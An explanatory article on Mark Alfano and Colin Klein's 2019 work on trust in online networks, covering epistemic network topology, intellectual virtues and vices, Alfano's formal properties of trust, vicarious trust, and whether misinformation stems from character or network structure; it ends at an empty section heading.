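# Mark Alfano and Colin Klein on Trust in Online Networks

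## What did Alfano and Klein argue in 2019?

In *Trust in a Social and Digital World* (2019), Mark Alfano and Colin Klein argue mainly that social epistemology's usual unit of study, one speaker and one listener, is too small for the Internet. Mandi Astola and Alfano, in a 2024 entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, define social epistemology as the study of knowledge and related phenomena as they play out in social interactions. The short essay opened a published exchange about how people should trust when they get their information through large online networks. Alfano is a philosopher who writes on character and on how people come to know things through one another. He worked at the Australian Catholic University and Delft University of Technology in 2019 and later moved to Macquarie University. Klein is a philosopher at the Australian National University whose work includes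 studies of how people post on online conspiracy forums.

### Trust, reliance and networks

Reliance is counting on a person or thing to behave in a certain way, with no expectation about its reasons. A woman who has just moved to a river town relies on her kettle, which has no reasons, to switch itself off when it boils. After a flood, she asks the man across the road whether the tap water is safe. She is relying on him too, but in a matter she cares about, and she also expects him to treat her counting on him as a reason to answer carefully. That extra expectation turns reliance into trust. She would be annoyed if the kettle failed, but the neighbour would let her down if he casually told her the water was fine without knowing.

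The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes that philosophers disagree a good deal about what trust is. The definition here is close to one that the philosopher Karen Jones developed. Alfano and Klein themselves define neither word in the essay, and they use "trusting", "relying" and "depending" fairly interchangeably.

The neighbour never tested the water. He heard the news from a plumber, who heard it from an engineer at the waterworks. These people and the channels through which they inform one another form an epistemic network. The network's topology is the pattern of its links. Suppose four more neighbours tell the woman that the water is safe. If all five phoned the waterworks separately, she has five reports, but if all five heard it from the plumber, she has one report repeated five times, and it is only as good as the plumber. The neighbours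 could be equally honest in both cases, and she could not tell which case she was in by looking at any one of them. Suppose the plumber also runs the town's group chat, which has 900 members, while most people in town pass news to a dozen others. The plumber is then a hub, a member with far more links than most.

### Five changes, each of them welcome

Alfano and Klein start from the old problem that nobody can check more than a small part of the world in person. Everyone depends on others for the rest, and those others are sometimes mistaken and sometimes have reason to mislead. Social media complicates the problem because falsehoods now arrive through friends and family, whom people already trust. They cite a 2017 survey in which the average Australian spent almost ten hours a week on social media.

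They then list five ways in which the Internet differs from earlier epistemic networks. People have access to more information (volume), and it reaches them more quickly and easily (velocity). More accurate information is available to them (veracity), from more diverse sources (variety), and they have more power to make themselves heard (voice). For anyone who wants to believe truths and avoid errors, each change looks like a gain. Psychologists call people "cognitive misers" because they economise on thinking. Some early enthusiasts expected a kind of utopia in which this habit would serve people well, because they would spend less effort on basic mental tasks and have more attention left for hard, collaborative inquiry.

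More volume and variety make accurate sources harder to find, and greater velocity and voice make the search harder still. People can have more accurate information (veracity) and still have more difficulty finding it, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a reader once had ten sources on some question, eight of them reliable, and now has a thousand, 300 of them reliable. She has gained 292 reliable sources, but the chance that a source she picks at random is reliable has fallen from 80% to 30%. Voice causes much of the problem, because spammers, trolls, practical jokers and the honestly misinformed can publish as easily as anyone else. Velocity cuts the time she can spend on each item. Variety may not reach her if she settles into a filter bubble, a feed that screens out what she is unlikely to want, or an echo chamber, a group whose members learn to distrust outsiders.

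As an account of how good things can combine badly, this is convincing. As a description of what has happened, it is thinner. Alfano and Klein offer no measurements for the five changes, and they don't estimate how much harder the search has become. To show the urgency of the problem they point to the influence of Cambridge Analytica, a political marketing firm, on elections in Britain, the United States and Kenya, and their one reference is a 2017 BBC report on the firm's work in Kenya. That a firm worked on a campaign is weak evidence that it moved many votes. (David Coady, in his reply, goes further and attacks the idea of a new and growing problem altogether.)

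### The two guiding questions

This diagnosis leads to what Toby Handfield, one of the contributors, called the "two neatly contrasting questions" that organise the exchange. The first is which epistemic dispositions people should have, given the topology of their networks. The second is which network structures are more likely to produce epistemic goods, such as true belief and knowledge, given the dispositions people actually have.

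Some notation that is not in the essay makes the contrast exact. Let G(d, n) stand for the epistemic goods that people with dispositions d get from network n. The first question is which d is best for a fixed n, and the second is which n is best for a fixed d. An individual can act on an answer to the first. Acting on an answer to the second usually takes someone with power over the network, and Alfano and Klein mention "policy-level decision-makers" in their conclusion.

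Alfano and Klein only sketch the answers. They suggest that the first answer might stress scepticism or open-mindedness, but these can conflict, and they don't say which should take priority or when. The second would sort networks into types and identify the communities at special risk. For this, they cite formal models in which researchers simulate groups of simplified inquirers and vary who can talk to whom.

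Dividing the problem this way is useful, but the two answers depend on each other. In the river town, a newcomer does well to follow the majority if the neighbours check separately. If they all repeat what the plumber says, the town needs a few awkward people who ask "how do you know?" So the best disposition varies with the network. The best network also varies with people's dispositions, since a single hub serves a town of majority-followers badly, while a town of awkward questioners could probably live with one. If a platform redesigns itself to suit credulous users, scepticism becomes less necessary, and the answer to the first question changes. Alfano and Klein expect influence in both directions, since they want research on how people's epistemic capacities "might shape and be shaped by" their networks. They do not explain how to answer the questions when d and n both change.

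### Do new networks call for new virtues?

The essay's central philosophical argument is about intellectual virtues, the character traits that help people know things. Following the philosopher Philippa Foot, Alfano and Klein take virtues to be the dispositions people need in the environment they inhabit. They argue that the Internet has changed that environment significantly, so the appropriate virtues have changed too. They make a parallel argument about vices, the dispositions people need to avoid. They add that the right virtues may depend on a person's position in a network and on the network's overall structure.

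One can accept both premises and still resist the conclusion. A careful driver slows down on ice and speeds up on a dry motorway, but exercises the same virtue in both cases. Perhaps open-mindedness, care and intellectual courage are likewise the same traits online as offline, even if they call for different behaviour.

Foot's premise doesn't settle whether a new environment can turn a virtue into a vice or only changes how the virtue is exercised, because it leaves open how finely to describe a disposition. A disposition described broadly, as "giving each source the weight it deserves", is a virtue in any environment, and only its exercise changes. But one described narrowly, as "hearing out any stranger who claims to know something", may serve well in a village and badly on an anonymous forum, so it can turn from a virtue into a vice.

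The essay's best evidence for the stronger reading is gossip. Alfano and Brian Robinson had argued in 2017 that a disposition to gossip appropriately is a virtue in some social contexts, and other researchers had found that even unreliable gossip can be useful in a suitably structured network. So a habit that most people consider a vice can become a virtue in a different setting. But the argument depends heavily on the word "appropriately". A defender of constant virtues could say that the virtue is good judgement about what to pass on, which sometimes means gossiping.

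Alfano and Klein describe a virtuous communicator who speaks, listens and passes things on well. She also monitors the structure of her own and other people's networks, and what those people believe about the networks they are in, to decide which lines of trusted communication to open and which to shut down. Someone with a dozen acquaintances barely needs this skill. In *Social virtue epistemology and epistemic exactingness*, Harris (2025) describes a wider development in the same direction, which treats some virtues and vices as oriented toward building and engaging with the social environment instead of directly shaping a person's own beliefs. Such traits are not obviously new, since people chose their confidants long before there were social media feeds. The monitoring is also very demanding, and most users cannot see the links beyond their own.

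The wider debate over online virtues has not settled the matter either. Lukas Schwengerer proposed a set of intellectual virtues for online environments in 2020, and Smart and Clowes (2021) responded in *Intellectual Virtues and Internet-Extended Knowledge*. In his reply, *Revisiting Online Intellectual Virtues*, Schwengerer (2021) took some of their questions to be about why anyone should approach the Internet with a theory of good intellectual character at all.

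On balance, the weaker claim, that networks change how people exercise the virtues, looks secure, while the stronger claim, that networks change the virtues themselves, looks unproven. What a careful person has to do depends on the network, and nobody can work that out from the name of a trait. If only the exercise changes, people who are already careful mainly need to learn how their networks are built, but if the virtues themselves change, even careful people may have habits to unlearn.

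### Hubs, platforms and rewiring

Position matters most for hubs. Alfano and Klein borrow a notion of epistemic power from Alfred Archer and colleagues, meaning the ability to "influence what people think, believe, and know", and to help or hinder others in doing the same. Hubs have far more of this power than average, so they need to think carefully about which messages they amplify to audiences that can run to millions or even billions. The reasoning can be reconstructed with an example. If the plumber and the newcomer are equally likely to pass on a false report, his mistake reaches 900 people and hers reaches a dozen, so the same level of care leaves much more expected harm in his case. The essay leaves open how much more care he should take and whether he should stay silent when unsure.

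Alfano and Klein make a technical slip in this passage by treating "small world" and "rich club" as two names for networks in which information flows through hubs. In a small-world network, a short chain of acquaintances connects almost any two members. This doesn't require hubs. For example, a ring of people who know their near neighbours becomes a small-world network if a few of them also have long-distance friendships. In a rich club, the best-connected members also connect heavily to one another. The point about hubs still holds, but only for networks that have them.

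Platforms can change the links along which hubs pass messages. Companies such as Twitter and Facebook continuously adjust the algorithms that build users' feeds, suggest new connections and block some users. According to Alfano and Klein, all of this rewires an epistemic network "by adding or subtracting lines of trusted communication". A suggestion adds a link if the user accepts it, while a block removes a member and all of that member's links. A change to the feed may leave every link in place but alter how much travels along each one.

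It is less clear whether any of this rewires *trust*. A platform can show someone a stranger's posts, but it can't make her expect anything of the stranger. It can also decide which of the people she already trusts she hears from today, and that may be the greater power, since it draws on trust the platform did nothing to earn. Alfano and Klein mention a separate method, which is to undermine the trust that lets a problematic message spread. This method acts on her attitude and leaves the channel unchanged.

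Their main example of a network gone wrong is the online conspiracy forum. Psychologists had often explained conspiracy belief by the peculiarities of individual believers. Alfano and Klein reply that it is also social, because it helps people build stories of resistance and a sense of who they are. They also cite research on the HPV vaccine, which protects against a cancer-causing virus, as a sign that social connections matter about as much as the content of messages. They write that "media coverage" of vaccination depends partly on what people see on Twitter, but the title of the Twitter study they cite refers to vaccine coverage, the share of people vaccinated. A correlation with vaccination rates is more worrying, but it would still leave open whether the posts changed minds or merely reflected them.

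Alfano and Klein expect a site's design to matter, so that fast, anonymous commentary should work differently from slow discussion in which people keep track of reputations. But they observe that Reddit contains both notoriously toxic communities and surprisingly well-ordered ones, so Reddit's basic design can't be the whole explanation.

### The missing model of secure trust

Early in the essay, Alfano and Klein say that judging an epistemic environment requires three things: establishing which virtues people need in networks like the Internet, studying how real online communities are built and how information moves through them, and developing a philosophical model of "secure trust" that takes networks into account. They do not supply that model. They use the phrase once, without defining it, and never say what would make trust secure, such as a low chance of betrayal, good evidence about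 the source, or a network that catches errors before they spread. Their stated aim was to "kickstart a discussion", and Alfano had already published work on the topology of trust that such a model could draw on.

### Publication history

The essay first appeared in the *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective*, volume 8, issue 10, pages 1–8. The Collective lists the whole exchange as Special Issue 5, which Alfano and Klein edited in 2019–2020. Alfano's website lists the contents under the essay's title, *Trust in a Social and Digital World*, and shows twelve contributions after the introduction. Jeroen de Ridder and Neil Levy wrote two each. The others came from Marco Meyer, Emily Sullivan, J. Adam Carter with Daniella Meehan, William Tuckwell, Coady, Handfield, Cailin O'Connor, and Stephan Lewandowsky with Anastasia Kozyreva and James Ladyman.

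Five years later, the introduction appeared again as Alfano and Klein (2024), *Trust in a Social and Digital World*, in *Social Epistemology*, volume 38, pages 669–673. Carter and Meehan (2024), *Vices of Distrust*, comes directly after it in issue 6, on pages 674–682. The issue also included new work. Reimann, who had no part in the 2019 discussion, contributed *Costly displays in a digital world* (2024), on pages 709–726. Handfield's first contribution was about evolutionary biology and cooperation, but his *Regulating social media as a public good* (2024), on pages 743–758, is about economics and taxes. De Ridder may be in the issue as well, because he published *Online Illusions of Understanding* (2022) in the same journal, on the theme of one of his 2019 pieces, and the sixteen pages between Reimann and Handfield would fit one more article.

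It is unclear whether Alfano and Klein revised their introduction for the journal. The Australian National University's catalogue record for the 2024 version gives the same title and a length of five pages, and mentions no revision. The 2019 version is eight pages long, more than three of them references, but its layout is different, so the page counts don't show whether the text changed. Carter and Meehan certainly revised their paper, *Vices of distrust*. The 2019 version covers the vices of closed-mindedness, arrogance and emulousness (a spirit of rivalry). The 2024 version adds capitulation and negligence, along with a passage on COVID-19 vaccination that Carter and Meehan date to September 2021, although the PhilArchive database lists this version as a "reprint".

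## How can trust spread through a network?

The model of secure trust that Alfano and Klein asked for would have to explain how trust spreads from one person to the next. Alfano has worked on such an account, alone and with Nicole Huijts, and it begins with two people.

### Being trustworthy, and letting people know

Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, take two definitions from a 2012 paper by Karen Jones. Under one, an electrician is trustworthy toward a customer with respect to wiring if she is competent at it and would treat his counting on her as a compelling reason to do what he is counting on her to do. Because the definition concerns what she would do, she can be trustworthy toward someone who never calls her. A compelling reason doesn't have to override every other reason, so she can still be trustworthy if she leaves a job because her own house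 is on fire.

If nobody can tell this electrician from a bad one, much of her trustworthiness is wasted. People who need her have to guess or do the wiring themselves, and she misses out on the income and esteem their trust would bring. So Jones also defines rich trustworthiness, which requires that the customer can count on the electrician in at least some fields and that she is willing and able to signal reliably which ones. Someone who honestly says he can't be relied on for anything doesn't qualify. The signals must cover limits as well as strengths, so an electrician who says "don't ask me about gas" meets this requirement better than one who can do both wiring and gas work but leaves people guessing.

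Jones's definitions concern one person's stance toward another. Alfano and Huijts extend them to people in general with a notion of global rich trustworthiness. Since nobody can be trustworthy toward everyone, it comes in degrees, which depend on whom a person responds to, in which fields, and how compelling she finds their dependence. Alfano and Huijts don't explain how to combine these factors. A surgeon who never fails a patient but lets everyone else down and a man who would do anything for his six friends each score high in a different way, but the definition doesn't determine which of them is more trustworthy.

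They also apply the idea to the person who does the trusting. An investor is richly trusting toward an entrepreneur if there are fields in which he is willing to depend on her, and he can and will reliably signal which ones. This helps her too, because she needs to find backers. Someone with no reputation for trusting can start with small "test" dependencies, trusting a person slightly to find out what that person is like.

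Alfano and Huijts first describe a trusting person as someone who extends trust when it is warranted, but their definition of rich trustingness omits this condition. A gullible man who tells everyone that he believes whatever he hears meets the definition, and swindlers will notice his signal as easily as honest people do. The definition should probably require that the trust be warranted.

*Richly Trustworthy Allies*, William Tuckwell's contribution to the 2019 exchange, applies Jones's term to politics. Tuckwell, writing in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective (SERRC), starts from the idea that an ally is an individual who supports a non-dominant group in pursuing its justice-based interests. Alfano and Klein introduce his essay as a closer look at hubs and what they choose to amplify. On Jones's definition, an ally with a million followers would owe the group good intentions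 and a reliable signal of what it can count on him to do, since he might be excellent at publicising a march but poor at speaking for the marchers.

In an experiment that the researchers described in Fortune (2024), activists viewed allies more favourably when the allies were highly trustworthy and had little influence, while liberals who were not activists had no preference between more and less trustworthy allies. If activists want allies with little influence, a hub starts at a disadvantage, however carefully he signals. But the finding is about how people perceived allies, not whether the less influential ones did more for the cause.

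### Alfano's four properties

In *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, Alfano says that trusting someone in a field means relying on their competence, goodwill and good sense. Someone who borrows a car, for example, has to be able to drive in the rain and must not plan to gamble the car away. He also needs the sense not to leave it unlocked on a bad street or lend it to someone the owner distrusts. Good sense, which Alfano adds to the usual pair, matters because no owner can list every contingency in advance (he would forgive the borrower for driving on ice to escape kidnappers, for instance), and an owner who tries will soon cause offence.

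Whether trust requires goodwill is more controversial. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Annette Baier, for whom trust involves relying on someone's goodwill, with Katherine Hawley, who denies that motives or goodwill distinguish trust from reliance. Alfano's network analysis mostly doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because it needs only the fact that one person trusts another.

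He draws people as nodes and trust as arrows. An arrow from x to y, written x→y, means that x trusts y in some fixed field. He then considers four properties that such a network can have.

| Property | Condition, for all x, y and z | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | if x→y, then y→x | the people you trust also trust you |
| Reflexive | x→x | you trust yourself |
| Euclidean | if x→y and x→z, then y→z | the people you trust also trust each other |
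| Transitive | if x→y and y→z, then x→z | you trust whomever your trustees trust |

Alfano argues for symmetry with the example of a road trip on which one person drives and the other reads the map. If the driver doesn't trust the map-reader, she will try to do both jobs, and may get lost or crash. The map-reader may take offence and abandon the trip. Alfano also gives reasons for the driver to return the map-reader's trust, such as fairness and shared history. A third, weaker reason is that if she thinks he was right to trust her driving, he has shown some judgement about driving, so perhaps he can read a map as well. By that reasoning, everyone who trusts a competent person earns some credit for doing so, and a flatterer could exploit this.

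On reflexivity, he points out that trust from others can restore a person's confidence and so let her attempt more. Her self-trust can also give others a reason to trust her, but only if it is measured, since wildly overconfident people trust themselves completely.

The Euclidean property lets people check on someone they all trust, while transitivity lets them extend trust beyond the people they know. Alfano draws part of his case for transitivity from Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated American combat veterans. Shay held that a community begins with a third person, when each believes the other two will protect his interests while he is out of the room.

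If trust is reflexive and Euclidean, it is also symmetric and transitive. A man who trusts himself is one of his own trustees, so if his trustees all trust each other, the people he trusts must trust him back. This makes trust symmetric. In a symmetric network, Euclidean and transitive trust are equivalent, because both mean that two people who each share mutual trust with a third person also trust each other. Alfano's reasons for the properties are still distinct, since checking on a friend is a different purpose from meeting a stranger.

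### A star of five people

Suppose Hana is a financial adviser with four clients, Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee. The field is honesty about money. Hana and each client trust each other, but the clients never talk to or trust one another. The network is therefore a star with Hana as the hub. Leaving self-trust aside, each of the five people could trust four others, so the network has 8 of 20 possible arrows.

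Now Hana loses some of the money and tells each client that a one-off mistake at the bank has delayed their payment. This is plausible to a client who knows of only one late payment. Four late payments with the same excuse would look like fraud, but only Hana knows about all four. Alfano cites research that finds star networks around sexual predators and their victims, and in financial and academic fraud.

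If Ann and Ben come to trust each other, the network gains two arrows, for a total of 10. These two clients can now compare their stories, while Cal and Dee still hear only from Hana. Hana has to be careful with Ann and Ben even before they compare anything. If she is honest, the new link also gives them better reason to trust her, since she is behaving well under some scrutiny.

The network becomes fully Euclidean only when all six pairs of clients trust each other, which takes all 20 arrows. But three such links, say between Ann and Ben, Ben and Cal, and Cal and Dee, are enough for word to reach every client without going through Hana, and they bring the total to only 14 arrows. This example supports Alfano's recommendation to make sensitive networks "more Euclidean", though the first few links provide most of the benefit.

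The example also assumes that people who trust each other talk. An arrow in Alfano's paper stands only for trust, and Ann and Ben could trust each other without ever mentioning money. The links in Alfano and Huijts's later paper stand for channels of communication as well as attitudes, which suits this argument better.

### Closed groups

Alfano notes that when trust in a network is symmetric, reflexive and transitive, it is what mathematicians call an equivalence relation, like "has the same birthday as". Such a relation divides people into closed groups with no trust between them, a standard consequence that he doesn't mention.

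To see why, take everyone whom Ann trusts, including Ann herself. By symmetry and transitivity, all of these people trust each other. Suppose one of them, Ben, also trusts Olga, who is outside the group. Then by transitivity Ann trusts Olga too, so Olga must be in the group after all. The same follows if Olga trusts Ben, because by symmetry Ben then trusts her. So nobody in the group can trust, or be trusted by, anyone outside it. If two separate groups of five have all four properties and a friendship forms between them, either the other 24 pairs across the groups must also become friends or the network loses at least one of the properties.

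One closed group could logically contain everybody, but in practice it would need too many arrows. A complete group of 15 people needs 210 arrows between its members, and one of 150 needs 22,350. Alfano expects communities that come close to his ideal to have between three and fifteen members, so any larger population has to split.

Alfano draws on psychology to warn that communities of trust tend to become insular. Successful groups have possessions to defend. Their members often define themselves by contrast with outsiders, and fighting outsiders strengthens their bonds. He also mentions oxytocin, a hormone that some researchers associate with favouring one's own group, and cites a critical review of that research. He concludes that people can reduce these drawbacks but can't eliminate them.

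The logical result partly supports Alfano's view, since it makes insularity part of the ideal even for people without prejudices. But it shows only an absence of trust between groups, while Alfano also worries about distrust, which he defines by replacing goodwill with malice. It also applies to one field at a time, so two families might keep their secrets from each other and still share a mechanic. Real communities can avoid complete closure by not extending some friendships between groups, but whoever holds such a friendship becomes a small hub through whom each side hears about the other.

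### Trusting a stranger through a friend

In a community too large for everyone to know everyone, people have to trust through intermediaries, which Alfano calls vicarious trust. The woman in the river town vicariously trusts the plumber about water if she trusts her neighbour about water, the neighbour trusts the plumber about water, and she trusts the neighbour's judgement about whom to trust on the subject. She may never have heard of the plumber. Alfano adds that if she got to know him, she would come to trust him directly. This seems too strong, because all three conditions could hold and she could still find that the plumber is incompetent.

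Delegation means empowering someone to extend trust on your behalf, and ratification means confirming afterwards that they extended it well. A boss who learns that her employee has subcontracted a task to someone she distrusts will probably refuse to ratify the choice, and may stop trusting the employee too. Vouching puts the intermediary at risk, because a neighbour who vouches for a plumber makes himself accountable if the plumber fails, whether through betrayal or incompetence.

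Alfano uses an example from *The Walking Dead*, a television series about a zombie plague. The leader of a walled town tells Rick Grimes that her recruiter says she can trust him. Grimes replies that the recruiter doesn't know him, and that he has killed people to keep his own group alive. She decides to trust him largely because of that answer, so direct acquaintance gives her a better reason to trust him than the recruiter's word did.

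But why should a friend's trust in a stranger count for anything? Alfano and Huijts argue as follows. If the woman trusts her neighbour on water, she thinks he is competent on the subject. People who are competent at something tend to be better than average at judging who else is, as pianists are with pianists. So the neighbour's trust in the plumber is some evidence that the plumber is competent. She also thinks that the neighbour responds to her dependence on him. It would be self-defeating for him to do that and knowingly send her to someone he expects to betray her, like a man who locks a door while trying to walk through it. So his trust is also some evidence that the plumber will treat her well. The conclusion is only that she has a *pro tanto* reason to trust the plumber, meaning one that counts in favour but that other reasons can outweigh. (Both papers once print "B trusts C" where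 the argument needs "B trusts D".)

The half about competence is sound as far as it goes. The half about responsiveness moves too quickly from trusting to recommending. Jones's basic definition makes trustworthiness relative to a partner, so the plumber may be trustworthy toward the neighbour, his brother-in-law, and careless with everyone else. The woman then learns very little from the neighbour's trust about how the plumber will treat her. If the neighbour vouches for the plumber to her, this problem is mostly solved, because the neighbour has to consider her case and will answer for it if he is wrong.

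Long chains weaken the reason further. Suppose each link is sound nine times in ten, independently of the others, and the final reason is good only if every link is sound. Then a chain of three links is sound 73% of the time, a chain of five 59%, and a chain of seven 48%. Alfano and Huijts accept that shorter chains are generally more robust.

Several friends can make up for a weak chain if they formed their opinions independently, unlike the neighbours who all repeated the plumber's report. Suppose half the town's tradesmen are good, and each of the woman's friends would vouch for four in five of the good ones and one in five of the bad. One friend's word raises the chance that a tradesman is good from 50% to 80%. A second friend's word raises it to 94% if she formed her own opinion, but leaves it at 80% if she is repeating the first.

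Transitive trust makes it hard to tell these cases apart. If one member of a group of fifteen knows a newcomer and the other fourteen accept him on her word, the diagram shows fifteen identical arrows pointing at him, even though fourteen of those people are relying on her judgment. The more completely trust spreads, the harder it is to tell from the arrows who checked.

People online often share things without vouching for them. *How online misinformation works* (2025) applies costly signalling theory to digital communication. The theory holds that communicators stay honest because they stand to lose something by deceiving others. A neighbour who vouches for a bad plumber may lose a friend, but someone who shares a bad post loses little, because he can say that he only thought it was interesting or that it was a joke. Alfano and Klein summarise a related problem from Emily Sullivan's reply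 in the 2019 exchange, which is that a joke can travel so far from its author that people reasonably take it for testimony. The argument for transitive trust assumes that an intermediary cares what happens to the listener and means to recommend something, but a person who shares a post may do neither.

### Short paths and the motive to help

The chains described so far carry trust toward a stranger, but information about need has to travel the other way, because people can't respond to a dependence they don't know about. Alfano and Huijts say that one person can become responsive to another only if a short path of communication connects them, since every extra step adds noise and bias. This is right about particular needs. A neighbour two steps away may hear that the woman has a newborn baby and needs boiled water, while someone six steps away may hear only that she is "having trouble with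 the water". But the claim is too strict as a general rule, because the engineer at the waterworks can respond to the whole town's dependence on him without having heard of her.

Short paths also complicate the case against stars. Hana's star connects five people with four two-way links, and no other arrangement of four links gives a shorter average path. Two people in the star are 1.6 steps apart on average, compared with 2 if the same five people stood in a line. So the shape that best hides a hub's misconduct also keeps people close together with few links, as long as the hub passes things on faithfully.

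Even a path that carries information perfectly provides only knowledge, which people may not act on. A landlord can know exactly how cold his tenant is and still leave the boiler broken. Alfano and Huijts list three motives that might move him to fix it: goodwill, which people build by laughing, singing or grieving together; solidarity, which he has if he shares the tenant's interests and cares about them; and concern for his reputation. Short paths also strengthen this last motive, because gossip travels along them. They cite the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate that at least 60% of conversation is gossip about relationships and personal experiences.

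Handfield's reply to Alfano and Klein, *What Evolutionary Biology Can Tell Us About Cooperation (and Trust) in Online Networks*, approaches cooperation from biology. A textbook calculation from that field, not specific to his essay, shows why reputation depends on the network. Suppose doing a favour takes 1 point from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, and people refuse favours to anyone they know to have refused one. A person who refuses today saves 1 point. If q is the probability that the next potential helper has heard about the refusal, the person loses 3q points on average by refusing, so helping is the better choice only when q is greater than one third. The value of q is higher when paths through the network are short and lower when people can use throwaway accounts.

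The calculation does not require anyone to treat another person's need as a reason to act. The landlord who mends the boiler only because tenants talk would leave it broken if they stopped talking, so his tenant can rely on him without trusting him. Handfield is therefore sensible to put "and Trust" in brackets in his title. Gossip also enforces whatever a group approves of, which in a closed group can include hostility to outsiders. Handfield later wrote about such closed groups in a paper that, according to SERRC, addresses how ideologically uniform, insulated networks form on social media.

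## Do failures of trust online come from character or from the network?

If one of Hana's clients loses her savings, a friend might say that she was too trusting, or that she had no way of hearing from the other clients. Character and networks are also the two main explanations for why people believe falsehoods online or refuse to believe experts, and both have some support. Character traits help predict who accepts false stories, but networks affect which stories reach people and how easily they can check them. Character also influences which networks people choose. The main studies each measured one side better than the other, so nobody can yet say which matters more.

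### The case for character

In *Vice Epistemology*, Cassam describes intellectual vices as character traits that impede effective and responsible inquiry, and he thinks they sometimes help to explain belief in conspiracy theories. Marco Meyer tested this idea in his contribution to the 2019 exchange. According to O'Connor's *Intellectual Vice and Social Networks?*, Meyer used an online survey to measure four vices: intellectual arrogance, vanity, boredom and fragility (roughly, taking correction badly). He also asked participants whether they agreed with various conspiracy theories, such as that President Obama was not born in the United States, and how credible they found a mix of real and fake news items. The vices correlated significantly with the responses to both, even after Meyer controlled for age, gender, education, religion and political affiliation. The correlations are therefore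 unlikely to be due to chance, though they aren't necessarily large.

Meyer and Alfano, in *Fake news, conspiracy theorizing, and intellectual vice*, report two studies, one of them pre-registered. They again found that a simple questionnaire predicted how many fake articles and conspiracy theories people accepted. This time their controls included household income, ethnicity and news consumption. They conclude that people can report their own intellectual vices fairly well, which is a little surprising, since arrogant people might be expected not to recognise their arrogance. Klein and Cassam each wrote a commentary on the chapter for *Social Virtue Epistemology* (2022), edited by Alfano, Klein and de Ridder. In a further paper, listed on PhilArchive, Meyer, Alfano and Boudewijn de Bruin report that epistemic vice also predicts acceptance of Covid-19 misinformation.

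People can also trust too little. Carter and Meehan call the traits responsible "vices of distrust", and by distrust they mean active suspicion, not just a lack of trust. Their original three vices each have an online example:

- **Closed-mindedness.** Sam, a supporter of gun rights, has settled on the view that violent video games cause most gun accidents involving children. While scrolling through Twitter he comes across a 2019 Oxford study that contradicts it, and he immediately wonders whether the researchers fiddled with the numbers.
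- **Emulousness.** An investigator for America's National Football League concluded that the quarterback Tom Brady was in on a scheme to deflate footballs. Fans of Brady's team then set up a "Deflategate Truther" blog to attack the science in the report.
- **Arrogance.** Someone shares a political article, a friend fact-checks it, and the first person protects her pride by distrusting the fact-checkers.

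These examples make the vices easy to recognise, but they don't show how common the vices are. The second vice also depends on which team a person supports. Carter and Meehan cite research in which 78% of the American left but only 12% of the right accepted that human activity is a central cause of global warming. The left was more suspicious about whether nuclear waste can be buried safely, with 20% trusting the evidence, compared with 37% of the right. A spirit of rivalry could explain why people on both sides distrust experts, but to explain which experts they distrust, one has to know whom they listen to.

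### The case for the network

O'Connor works on mathematical models of how information spreads. Most of these models treat everyone as an equally good reasoner, so any difference in the outcome must come from social factors such as who talks to whom. Zollman (2025) describes the relationship between network structure and belief as "quite complex", with a few general lessons. O'Connor accepts Meyer's finding and says modellers should take individual differences more seriously. But she points out that political affiliation and strength of religious belief also correlated strongly with how his participants responded to misinformation, and that both are related to who people spend time with and what information they regularly see.

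An invented example shows how a network could produce a correlation like Meyer's. A false story circulates widely in a rumour forum and hardly at all in a gardening forum, each with 100 members. In the rumour forum, 60 members believe the story and 70 are arrogant; in the gardening forum, 20 believe it and 30 are arrogant. Within each forum, arrogant people and others are equally likely to believe the story, but across both forums, 48% of the arrogant people believe it and 32% of the rest. A researcher who surveyed all 200 people would therefore find that arrogance predicts belief. Controlling for party or religion would remove the correlation only if those happened to match forum membership.

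Character may still matter in this example, because arrogance may have drawn people to the rumour forum. O'Connor asks whether people with intellectual vices connect to one another, and whether people pick up vices from those around them. A single survey can't distinguish these possibilities. Some of what looks like bad character may also be inexperience. Alfano and colleagues cite a study of the 2016 American election in which social media users over 65 shared seven times as much fake news as younger users, and O'Connor takes this gap as a sign that people can learn to handle misinformation.

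Some failures of trust require no vice in the person who ends up misinformed. Emily Sullivan's reply to Alfano and Klein gives the example of a joke that people come to take for testimony. Suppose a teenager in the river town jokes in the group chat that the waterworks is now bottling the flood. A friend forwards the message without the laughing face, and the friend's aunt, who has never met the teenager, reads a plain statement from someone she trusts. The aunt isn't gullible, though one could blame the friend. In *Outward-facing epistemic vice*, Harris (2022) argues that some epistemic vices mainly damage what other people know, and he includes traits that lead people to pollute the online environment. A networked failure can therefore also be a failure of character, but in someone other than the person misinformed.

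People may also reason sensibly from bad inputs. Levy argued in the exchange that conspiracy theorising may be rational; Lewandowsky, Kozyreva and Ladyman objected, and Levy answered them. His conclusion has some merit. If a woman thinks that officials would deny a cover-up whether or not there was one, their denial gives her no evidence either way, and she is right to ignore it. Her suspicion may also have a basis. Klein, Clutton and Dunn (2019), in *Pathways to conspiracy*, mention the theory that someone engineered HIV to decimate African-American communities. It appears to be more popular among people who know about the Tuskegee experiment, in which American government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. But if she counts every denial as further proof of the plot, nothing could change her mind, and her reasoning is at fault whatever network she is in.

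In *Fake News!*, Weatherall and O'Connor argue that models in which rational people polarise create special difficulties for defining fake news. Coady objects to the term "fake news", and de Ridder wrote a reply to him. According to the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Coady's targets include Meyer. But Meyer's finding doesn't depend on the term, because his participants rated particular news items, which can be checked for accuracy whatever we call them.

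In 2017 Levy advised people to cut themselves off completely from sources of fake news, because psychologists have found that false claims can influence even people who know they are false. Sullivan and Alfano, in *Vectors of Epistemic Insecurity*, reply that cutting off sources can itself be a vice. A person who drops one source depends more heavily on the rest, which may get worse over time, and she can't warn others about material she never sees. By contrast, a post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre argues that open networks can expose people to more objections than they have time to check, leaving even their true beliefs less justified.

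Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, defends academics who believed in @sciencing_bi, an anthropology professor on Twitter whom another user had invented. He argues that they behaved responsibly, and that people in well-functioning networks should keep trusting by default and let the network filter out deception. In this case, the story began to fall apart almost as soon as the inventor announced the professor's death. But how well this advice works depends on the network, and most people can't easily tell how well theirs filters out deception.

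### Counting independent sources

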